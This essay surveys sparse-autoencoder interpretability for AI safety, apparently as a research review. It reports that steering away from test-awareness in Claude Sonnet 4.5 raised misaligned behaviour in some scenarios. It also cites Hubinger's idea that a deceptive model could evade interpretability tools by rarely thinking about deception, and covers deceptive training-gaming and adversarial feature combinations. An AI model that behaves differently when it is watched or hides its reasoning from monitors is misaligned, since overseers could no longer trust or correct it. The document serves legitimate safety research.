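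This conclusion requires at least one direction that affects the behaviour more than random directions do and is plausibly linked to testing, but it does not require the right dictionary. In another experiment, with longer, multi-turn scenarios, at least two directions increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. One was the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content. The other was the difference between the fictional and real prompts, so the researchers could have found the effect without an SAE.

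Two stronger conclusions would depend on which directions the researchers chose. One is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in 8–9% of these scenarios if it did not recognise them as tests. Different directions gave rates from zero to 9%, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength by hand to make the effects as visible as possible while keeping the model coherent. The experiment does not show which of these rates is the true one.

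Steering had no effect on some tests, and Anthropic takes the differences between tests as a positive sign that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned". But misbehaviour could also stay at zero because the 14 directions missed some of the ways the model represents a test. Anthropic suspects that this representation is complex and has many dimensions. As with a failed audit, the negative result is convincing only if the set of directions is reasonably complete.

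Steering also doesn't show how much these directions matter when nobody changes them. The researchers measured the activity of four of the latents in 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier version of the model. Among answers that did not mention a test, this activity predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. The latents therefore explain a small part of the ordinary variation in behaviour, even though steering them can have a clear effect. The question remains open for newer models. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

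### Do different steering vectors do the same thing?

All 14 directions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often, but only some increased misaligned behaviour. Vectors that seem interchangeable on one measure can therefore differ on a more important one.

This affects how to read the experiments by Venkatesh and Kurapath, who argue that many different steering vectors are equivalent. Besides adding random vectors, they derived a vector for the same trait in two ways, as the average difference between contrasting prompts and as the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. Yet the texts produced with the two vectors differed only slightly in their trait classifier scores, with Cohen's *d* below 0.27 in every case.

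It would be surprising if partly opposite vectors really had the same effect on sentiment. The measure compares one steered text with another, not with an unsteered text, so the measured difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect or if the classifier missed the differences.

The outputs differ in the model's raw scores for the next token. In Qwen, the steering vector for formality moved these scores a distance of 43.7 from their unsteered values, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them another 40.9. For truthfulness, the added vector moved the scores slightly further than the steering vector had. In Llama, the added vectors moved the scores less than the steering vectors did, but at least half as far.

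Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison. Adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. But simple geometry predicts this. Suppose a steering vector changes the scores by $b$, a random vector of the same length changes them by $r$, and the two changes are at right angles. The ratio is then

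$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{b^2 + r^2}}$$

which is always below 1, and equals about 0.71 when $b = r$. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. They are what one would expect if the steering vector and the random vectors all had effects of similar size, so they are no evidence that the added vectors are harmless.

The experiments therefore show only that quite different vectors can score similarly on a chosen trait. Anyone who substitutes one vector for another has to repeat the tests for side effects.

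### Why switching off a latent may not remove a concept

In the example of coloured shapes, setting one latent to zero removed different things depending on the dictionary. In real dictionaries, splitting and composition can also spread one concept over several latents. If later layers read the concept as a linear probe would, they sum the contributions of these latents and of the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose three latents contribute 5, 3 and 1, and the unreconstructed part contributes 1. Setting the first latent to zero lowers the total from 10 to 5. Setting all three to zero still leaves 1 if the editor adds the unreconstructed part back, as is common. Even a small remainder may well be enough for later layers to use the concept.

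The latent to switch off also changes with the seed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, whether switching off a latent has the same effect as switching off its closest match in an SAE trained with another seed. Li removed one latent's contribution, ran the later layers, and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with the matching latent from the other SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

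In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes were not due to luck. But similar directions did not guarantee similar effects. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder failed. Replacing the match with a group of up to eight latents, or with a weighted sum of all latents in the second SAE, helped only a little. The weighted sum raised the lowest pass rate from 12% to just over 13%.

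In the setting with the lowest pass rate, these SAEs had 552 latents active at once on average, far more than most SAEs for language models, so the exact percentages may not apply to text. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of an instruction such as "switch off the bioweapons latent", which may describe a different edit in every dictionary.

### Unlearning with sparse autoencoders

Developers might want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for one of the models.

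Farrell and colleagues first edited a single latent that responds to text about evolution and natural selection. On one question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the unedited model gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero whenever it was active made no noticeable difference. They then forced it to negative values, which subtracts its direction from the activation. The correct answer became less likely at values between −10 and −15, and at around −20 the model gave one particular wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. Without editing, the latent's highest value on texts from this dataset was about 11.

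The edit made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orderings of this question's options. A model that has lost the relevant knowledge should guess, giving each option a probability near 25%. This model instead became confident in a false answer, which looks more like steering than forgetting.

Next, Farrell and colleagues compared edits to 10, 20 or 50 SAE latents with RMU, an existing method that adjusts the model's weights to alter its activations on hazardous text but not on other text. Both methods could reduce correct answers by similar amounts. The SAE edits damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, although they seemed to interfere less with predicting ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the way of using them would have to improve considerably to match RMU. Researchers have continued to develop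 the approach, for example in *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), which uses contrastive SAEs.

A further experiment suggests that the edits do not always work by removing a concept. Farrell and colleagues used the original latents to detect hazardous text but then pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen latents. This made unlearning much less effective in the newer Gemma model, so the original directions mattered there, but unlearning worked as well as before in the older one. In the older model, the latents may have served mainly to detect hazardous text and trigger a disturbance that many other directions would have caused just as well.

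### When is the knowledge gone?

An edit can change a model's test answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Farrell and colleagues point out that their method changes only activations, so the knowledge remains in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can leave out the edit. RMU changes the weights, but Farrell and colleagues cite an analysis in which Arditi and Chughtai recovered a significant share of the lost knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations of an RMU-edited model.

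A developer can use any dictionary, or none, to check whether an edit lowered a model's score on a particular set of questions. But if the knowledge is gone, no reasonable method should recover it, including rephrasing the questions, training the model further or changing its activations. A low score is therefore evidence that the knowledge is gone only to the extent that the developer has tried such methods.

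Whether an edit must remove knowledge or only change the model's outputs depends on who has access to the weights. If people can use the model only through a company's servers, the company can apply the edit to every request, and changing the outputs may be enough. If the developer publishes the weights, users can undo the edit, so the developer has to remove the knowledge itself.

A complete dictionary would help with the second case because it would show the editor everything at a given layer that carries the knowledge. Any complete dictionary would do, whether or not it was unique. But it would not be sufficient, because earlier layers would still compute the knowledge and the weights would still contain it. A developer who wants evidence of removal learns more from trying to recover the knowledge than from finding that a latent is inactive.

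### How many circuits explain one behaviour?

Researchers often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they credit with producing the behaviour. The components may be neurons, dictionary latents or attention heads, which move information between tokens. Researchers commonly require that the circuit still reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off.

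In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that meet such requirements in networks small enough to check almost every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They asked whether the network's internals show which way it uses.

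They searched in two directions:

- **From circuit to algorithm.** The researchers tried every possible subnetwork and kept those that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a subnetwork as a logical operation consistent with its activations. The subnetworks had 535.8 such readings on average, or 45,543 in total.
- **From algorithm to location.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

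As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had only a single interpretation of a single circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the second search. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four operations.

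These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits that differ in a single connection count separately. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there is little behaviour to compare. The first search shows that a subnetwork *can* compute XOR alone, but not that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale has to show why.

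### Circuits in language models

Uniqueness seems to depend on the units and the exact requirement. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined GPT-2 Small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. In each of the five seed models, exactly one pair among the 144 attention heads was sufficient by the study's criterion. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest sufficient circuit had three heads. A model can therefore have a unique smallest circuit even though another model with nearly the same behaviour has a different one.

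*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models, using questions that require combining two facts. It found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The choice of units can also change whether two tasks seem to share a mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks by the fraction of their combined parts that they share. With large components and one common search method, this overlap ranged from 0.62 to 1 in Gemma-2 models, and two quite different tasks had identical circuits. With individual neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19, apart from one pair of closely related tasks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes a similar measure for two circuits that explain the same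 task. It calls non-uniqueness strong if both circuits preserve the model's performance but share few connections, which excludes near-copies.

Search methods can disagree because some disrupt parts of a working model while others restore parts of a disrupted one, an explanation that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes to Heimersheim and Nanda. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce an answer. Disrupting one at a time never changes the answer, because the other still works, so neither seems important. But if the whole model is disrupted, restoring either component brings the answer back, so both seem important. When both components are necessary, disrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not repair it.

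### Do different dictionaries give the same circuit?

The explanation given by a circuit traced through a dictionary might also change if the dictionary were trained with another seed. The closest available test is in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026). Li trained SAEs on two adjacent layers of Pythia-70M with six seeds and compared the resulting attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each latent at one layer influences each latent at a later one.

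The graph is a matrix $W = EJD$. The columns of $D$ are the earlier latents' directions, $J$ describes how the model passes small changes on to the next layer, and $E$ is the later SAE's encoder. If one can write the directions of SAE $A$ as combinations of those of SAE $B$, so that $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$, then

$$W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M$$

and one graph translates exactly into the other. Real SAEs match only approximately, so Li measured how much of a graph the translation recovers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no influence at all. Pairing each latent with a single partner gave a score of 0.22 for the whole graph, while allowing combinations of a few latents gave 0.57.

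Researchers' diagrams normally show only the latents that are active on a given input. For the active part of one SAE's graph, Li's translation scored 0.85 when it could use every latent in the other SAE, but 0.47 when it could use only the active ones. Restoring the tenth of inactive latents closest to the activation cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Two researchers whose SAEs were trained with different seeds could therefore draw noticeably different diagrams of largely the same pattern of influence. Li tested only two neighbouring layers of one small model, not a complete circuit for a task.

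Li also shows that predicting the latents more accurately can make predictions of the model's behaviour less accurate. Standard graphs keep the same latents active after an intervention, but in public SAEs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In one pair of SAEs, a corrected graph that allows for these changes reduced the typical relative error in the predicted latent strengths from 0.74 to 0.12. But when Li used both graphs to predict how the intervention would change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, the corrected graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The corrected graph did worse because it left out changes in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

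Two dictionaries may also share features because many of those features correspond to single neurons, which researchers can study without a dictionary. Researchers often trace circuits with transcoders, dictionaries that approximate how a block of neurons turns inputs into outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds. In most configurations, more than half of the features shared by a pair corresponded to single neurons.

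### Which safety claims need the only explanation?

For many purposes, an explanation only needs to predict what the model will do or show how to control it, a position that Méloux and colleagues call pragmatic. Other purposes depend on how the alternative explanations overlap. Suppose a model can produce a harmful behaviour through any of three circuits, made up of components $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, c\}$ and $\{d, e\}$. A researcher who finds only the first might disable $a$ and conclude that the behaviour is gone. This blocks the first two circuits, but the model can still use the third. Disabling both $a$ and $d$ would block all three. Removing the behaviour therefore requires an edit that interrupts every circuit that can produce it, but does not require a unique explanation.

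| Claim | What has to be true | Must the explanation be the only one? |
|---|---|---|
| This component contributes to the behaviour | Changing it changes the behaviour | No |
| Disabling these components prevents the behaviour | Every circuit that can produce it uses at least one of them | No, but no circuit may avoid them all |
| Watching this component reveals every instance | Every circuit that can produce the behaviour uses it in a detectable way | No, but no circuit may bypass it |
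| The model behaved well for a harmless reason | No explanation that fits the evidence gives a dangerous reason | Only as far as the reason is concerned |
| This is the algorithm the model uses | No other algorithm fits the evidence | Yes |

Developers rarely need the last claim for a safety decision, but they often want to make the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's record on the invented scenarios has at least two possible explanations. The model may avoid misconduct in general, or it may do so when it recognises a test. These explanations predict different behaviour in real use, so a developer has to find out how much each contributes. Whether the model represents a test with one latent or twelve matters much less, unless the experiment misses some of those latents.

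## Does listing every relevant feature need a canonical basis?

Safety claims based on a full list of a model's features require the list to be complete, but most do not require it to be unique. For example, researchers can use any complete list to show that no feature does a certain thing. Completeness is very hard to achieve. Even large dictionaries lack latents for some concepts the model represents, and they leave part of each activation unexplained. A complete list might still not show what individually harmless features can do together.

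### The case for a full list

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argues that finding every feature could help researchers be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Behavioural tests cannot provide this confidence, because a model may behave well on every input tested and badly on another. With a full list, researchers could check each feature and draw conclusions about all of them, for example that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. The list would also help with "unknown unknowns", the problems nobody has thought to look for, because it would include the relevant features whether or not anyone suspected them.

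Superposition makes it hard to list every feature. If every feature had its own neuron, a list of neurons would be a list of features. Elhage and colleagues could train toy models without superposition, but these had a higher loss, and they expected that removing superposition from real models with a fixed number of neurons would make performance much worse. The alternative is to find the directions of all the features in an ordinary model. Someone who knew those directions could usually work out which features are present in an activation by compressed sensing, a technique for recovering many numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero.

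In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues qualify the argument. They expect any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, so they think it would be more useful to claim that deception features play no part in certain circuits, such as those that determine the model's answers to its user, than to claim that the model has no such features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, later found latents for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

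Elhage and colleagues also warn that local bases are not enough. In their toy models, features that occurred together tended to have directions at right angles to one another. This could make a model fairly easy to understand on a narrow range of inputs, such as medical notes, where only some features occur. But a safety claim has to hold for the full range of inputs, including those unlike the training data.

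*A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, draws a related distinction between best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means understanding some chosen part of a model, such as what one attention head does. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain mechanism anywhere. Safety depends mostly on worst-case transparency, since developers need to know that no part is dangerous. Hubinger is mainly concerned about models that behave well only to get through training and misbehave in situations their developers can't simulate. One way to rule this out would be to understand every part of a model, piece by piece, but he expects it to be easier to train models to be transparent throughout.

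### Which properties the claims require

An auditor who reports a hidden objective needs only one good example, but a single missing feature can make the claim "no feature does X" false. A list used to support that claim must therefore include every feature that could do X, though it does not have to be the only such list. In the example of coloured shapes, the dictionary with six separate latents and the one with nine combined latents were both complete.

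Suppose we want to show that the activations carry no information about size along a direction $z$, at right angles to all the colour and shape vectors. As with a linear probe, $z \cdot x = (D^{\mathsf{T}} z) \cdot f$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions and $f$ lists the strengths of its latents. Each component of $D^{\mathsf{T}} z$ is a measure of how far one dictionary entry points towards size. All six components are zero for one dictionary, and all nine are zero for the other, so we can use either dictionary to prove that $z \cdot x = 0$ for every object. The same test for blue gives nonzero values in both. The two dictionaries lead to the same conclusions even though they have no entry in common.

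The test has to use the entries' directions, since their labels can miss a property such as blue. The test is exact here only because the colours and shapes leave some directions unused. A real dictionary has more entries than the space has dimensions, and they normally span the whole space. Every direction then overlaps with at least one entry, and the person checking has to decide how much overlap is harmless.

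Unknown problems are harder to rule out, because there is no $z$ to test. A person or another model has to inspect each entry and recognise the danger, so the entries must be simple enough to understand, which is a weak form of atomicity. A complete list would be of little use here if every latent blended dozens of properties.

| Claim | Must the list be complete? | Must it be unique? | Must its entries be atomic? |
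|---|---|---|---|
| No feature represents a specified property | Yes, for that property | No | No |
| No feature is dangerous in a way nobody has thought of | Yes | No | Enough for someone to recognise the danger |
| No deception feature influences a certain circuit | Yes, and so must the list of routes into the circuit | No | Enough to separate deception from other properties |
| The model has exactly 40 deception features | Yes | Yes | No |
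| Entry 512 in one laboratory's list is entry 512 in another's | No | Yes, including the order | No |

Two laboratories that study the same model could avoid the problem in the last row by agreeing to use one published dictionary. Their reports would then be comparable, but the number 40 would still depend on which dictionary they chose, so it would not be a property of the model itself.

The third row is closest to what Elhage and colleagues hoped for, and it requires more than a list of features. Some methods trace circuits by replacing parts of a model with more readable substitutes. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the substitutes' errors carry some of the causal effect, and the traced circuits don't show how attention selects which tokens to draw on. A deception feature could therefore influence a circuit through the errors or through attention,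 even if the list of features were complete.

### Rare concepts need very large dictionaries

Stitching showed that small dictionaries lack features found in larger ones, but it could not show how far the largest are from complete. Measuring that requires concepts that the model is known to represent. Templeton and colleagues looked for such concepts in three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt, such as the name of a physicist, and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

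Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. They tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each, and counted a latent as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In a dictionary with $N$ live latents, a concept had a roughly even chance of having its own latent when it made up slightly less than $1/N$ of the text. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents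 to have a roughly even chance.

A model can learn a lot about a concept that appears only once in a billion tokens, since the concept would appear 10,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training data. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have learned about people who are only modestly well known, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens.

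Training compute grows faster than the dictionary. It is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and Templeton and colleagues suggest that data may have to grow in proportion to the number of latents. A billion live latents is about 83 times as many as 12 million. If the share of dead latents stayed the same, training would take roughly $83^2 \approx 7{,}000$ times as much compute, and that would cover only one layer. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, one open collection of SAEs with far smaller dictionaries took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The estimate of 7,000 extrapolates a 2024 trend well beyond its tested range, and better training methods could lower it.

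A set of latents can carry information about a concept even if no single latent is dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two latents could identify together, one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State. Someone who already knows which concept to look for can use a probe to combine such latents, but someone reading the list for unexpected problems would see two ordinary geography entries and have no reason to connect them. Missing latents therefore hinder the search for unknown unknowns most, and that search was one of the main reasons for wanting a list.

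This difference was large in a study of a model trained on records of chess games. The rules of chess supply a list of board properties in advance, such as which piece is on which square. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that linear probes detected these properties with a score of 0.98 out of 1. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 when the researchers could combine several reliable latents for each property, but only 0.48 when a single latent had to detect it. Much of the information was in the dictionaries, but it was spread across several latents per property.

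Rarity is an even greater problem if the model is deceptive. Hubinger suggests that a deceptive model that knew about interpretability tools could evade them by rarely thinking about deception. The relevant feature would then be rare in the SAE's training data, and dictionaries are least likely to have latents for rare features.

### How much of the activation remains unexplained

Researchers usually report the share of the variance in the activations that a dictionary explains. Variance is a squared quantity, which makes the remainder look smaller than it is. If a dictionary explains a share $v$ of the variance, the typical size of the residual $r = x - \hat x$ relative to the activation is

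$$\frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} \approx \sqrt{1 - v}$$

where both sizes are root-mean-square averages and $x$ is measured from the average activation. A dictionary that explains 90% of the variance therefore leaves a residual $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 32\%$ as large as the activation. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65%, so their residuals could be as much as 59% as large.

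The much better scores of some newer dictionaries can be misleading. Language models often produce huge values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. These values help control which tokens the model attends to, and can be nearly the same regardless of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of all variance lay along one direction, largely because of these values. An SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

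If $w_1$ is the share of the variance along this direction and the SAE makes almost no error there, then

$$\text{share unexplained elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{total share unexplained}}{1 - w_1}$$

For example, Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2 explained 99.6% of the total variance, but the dominant direction alone accounted for 97%. The unexplained 0.4% falls almost entirely within the other 3%, so the SAEs left about 13% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

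| SAE | Variance left unexplained | Typical size of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | Up to 35% | Up to 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, all directions (Delisle and Tan) | 0.04% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, outside the dominant direction | 33% | 57% |
| Range across models, outside the dominant direction (Delisle and Tan) | 12–33% | 35–57% |

The residual sizes in the table follow from the formula, and each is relative to the part of the activation under consideration.

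Delisle and Tan trained fairly small SAEs on only 5 million tokens, so larger ones may leave less variance unexplained. They also checked dictionaries released by other groups. Leaving out the dominant direction hardly changed the result for three collections, including Google's original Gemma Scope, but it roughly doubled the unexplained share for the newer Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope, the unexplained share rose by a factor of about 99. That factor fell to almost 1 when they dropped the 0.8% of activations with extreme values, as Qwen Scope's developers had done during training. A figure for explained variance therefore means little unless one knows how the developers treated extreme values.

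Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and then adding it back, so that the SAE could use its latents for the rest. The error outside that direction fell by 34% for Qwen but by less than 5% for the other models where they report this comparison, so most of the unexplained variance has some other cause.

Explained variance also doesn't measure how many features a dictionary has found. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only three of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. When some features were much more common than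 others, as they are in text, recovery ranged from 7% to 43% across designs. Almost all the features that the first two designs recovered in this case were among the most common.

Some of the residual consists of features that a better dictionary could include. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. Much of the general SAEs' error could be predicted linearly from the activation, which suggests that they had missed structure a dictionary could represent. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and more of it was nonlinear. Specialising helps with completeness but produces the kind of local basis that Elhage and colleagues considered insufficient. A developer would need specialised dictionaries for every subject a model knows, and would still have none for inputs outside those subjects.

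### Can harmless features combine into something harmful?

A perfect list of features might still miss a danger that comes from combining them. A model might have features for a colleague's writing style, the company's payroll system and urgent requests. None of them is suspicious alone, but together they could produce a fraudulent email. Hubinger thinks deception could be hidden in this way, in the interactions between parts that researchers already understand. Researchers can't check every combination, because 12 million latents form about 72 trillion pairs and many more groups of three or more.

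Small overlaps between directions can add up in a similar way. Suppose a later layer triggers a harmful action when the activation points far enough along a direction $w$. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, positive or negative. A reviewer who compared each latent with $w$ would dismiss overlaps this small. But if 64 latents are active at strength 1 and all their overlaps are positive, they contribute

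$$64 \times 0.036 \approx 2.3$$

which is more than twice what a latent pointing exactly along $w$ would contribute at the same strength. With random signs, the total would typically be only about $\sqrt{64} \times 0.036 \approx 0.3$. The dangerous case is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, but an attacker could search for inputs that produce it. Elhage and colleagues found a related effect in a toy model. When it began to use superposition, its vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled.

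Defenders of the enumerative approach can reasonably reply that if later layers detect a combination and act on it, they presumably represent it somewhere, so a complete list of features for every layer would include it. The nine combined latents for coloured shapes are examples. But this reply covers only combinations that the model detects. Several features could each make a different part of a harmful answer more likely without any feature representing the answer as a whole.

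In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested the simpler assumption that the latents for a phrase are the latents for its parts taken together. If so, the word "shovel" should activate the same latents whether or not the shovel is yellow, with perhaps a few more for the colour. They put nouns into the sentence "This is a ...", added up to five adjectives one at a time, and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

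Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents active on the plain noun, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. By contrast, in artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs combined latents almost exactly as expected.

Bolik and colleagues considered several explanations:

- **Absorption.** A specific latent for yellow shovels might replace a general one. But the results were similar for Matryoshka SAEs, whose design is meant to reduce absorption.
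- **Overlap between directions.** The adjective could slightly change the measured strength of other latents. They judged this unlikely to account for so many losses by itself.
- **Earlier use.** In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information. This leaves many losses unexplained.

The experiment shows that a reviewer who has examined the latents for two concepts separately can't reliably predict which latents will be active when the concepts occur together. It does not show that harmless features combine into harmful ones, and a probe might still be able to recover the concept of a shovel from the remaining latents. The experiment covers only nouns with adjectives, though it includes models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

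### Features that do not fit into one dictionary

A more basic objection is that a model's features may not form a dictionary. Using an SAE to list features assumes that the activation is a sum of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Each feature could have a direction without this being true, because different circuits can use overlapping descriptions of the same activation.

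Suppose a model represents foods by their tastes. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for sweetness and saltiness, and let salted caramel have the direction $c = (s + t)/\sqrt{2}$. When the text mentions salted caramel, the activation is $x = c$. One circuit recalls facts about salted caramel and measures $c \cdot x = 1$. Two other circuits respond to the taste of any food, and measure $s \cdot x \approx 0.71$ and $t \cdot x \approx 0.71$. The model uses all three numbers, but if a dictionary used them as the strengths of its latents, the reconstruction would be

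$$1c + 0.71s + 0.71t = 2c$$

which is twice the activation. An SAE has to attribute the activation to salted caramel, to the two tastes, or to some mixture, and each choice gives at least one latent a strength that differs from the number a circuit uses.

Even if salted caramel is just a combination of tastes, leaving foods like it off the list would make some simple circuits look complicated. A circuit that recalls facts about one food would appear to depend on many connections to dozens of tastes and textures. Leaving out the tastes instead would do the same to circuits that respond to sweetness, which would appear to depend on many connections to foods.

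In this example, a list can still include all three directions. But it must include every direction the model's circuits use, and accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that. A dictionary with only the two tastes reconstructs every food perfectly while omitting the third direction. Nobody knows how often real models work this way, though there is no obvious reason for all of a model's circuits to share one set of features.

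Researchers could instead start from the computation by splitting the model's weights into simple components and then seeing which directions each one reads. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls this parameter decomposition. The method's developers have reported results only for models with up to about 100 million parameters, and no outside group has checked the method.

### Limiting what the missing features could do

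A developer may not need a full list if anything missing from it could have only a small effect. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a model by a limited set of important features and proving that changes to everything else cannot alter a chosen safety measure by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The inspiration is renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for describing large-scale behaviour while ignoring small-scale detail. A physicist can often predict how a material will behave without tracking each atom, because the theory limits how much the details matter.

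For an SAE, the ignored part is the residual $r$. Let $g$ be a score that later layers compute from the activation, such as how strongly the model favours a harmful action. The guarantee would be

$$\lvert g(\hat x + r) - g(\hat x) \rvert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every input}$$

Like the claim that no harmful feature exists, this covers every input, but it doesn't require anyone to identify the missing features. It also doesn't require a unique dictionary, because each dictionary has its own residual and any dictionary with a small enough $\varepsilon$ is enough.

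The obvious way to calculate such a bound gives a useless answer with current residuals. Suppose first that the score is a simple weighted sum, $g(x) = w \cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1. The residual can change the score by at most its own length, $\lVert r \rVert$. If the activation has length 100 and the dictionary explains 90% of the variance, that limit is about 32. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a residual in a random direction would typically change the score by only $32/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.7$, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case, which is 48 times as large.

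Later layers can make the bound much looser. If each of 20 layers could multiply a difference by 1.5, the bound would grow by a factor of $1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$. The true effect may be far smaller, since few changes would be enlarged to the maximum at every layer, but a proof would have to show this.

The residual also has to be small on every input, whereas explained variance is an average. A dictionary could explain 90% of the variance overall and almost nothing on one input in a million. Developers can partly deal with this at runtime by calculating $x - \hat x$ for each token and stopping the model or calling for a review whenever it is too large.

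Greenspan and colleagues present a research agenda and expect rigorous guarantees to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They suggest testing real models by changing the supposedly unimportant parts of an activation and checking that the safety measure stays within its limit. Such a test can disprove a bound but not prove it, because it tries only some of the possible changes. They would also accept a probabilistic bound as a more achievable goal, but it would protect less well against an attacker, who can look for the rare inputs on which it fails.

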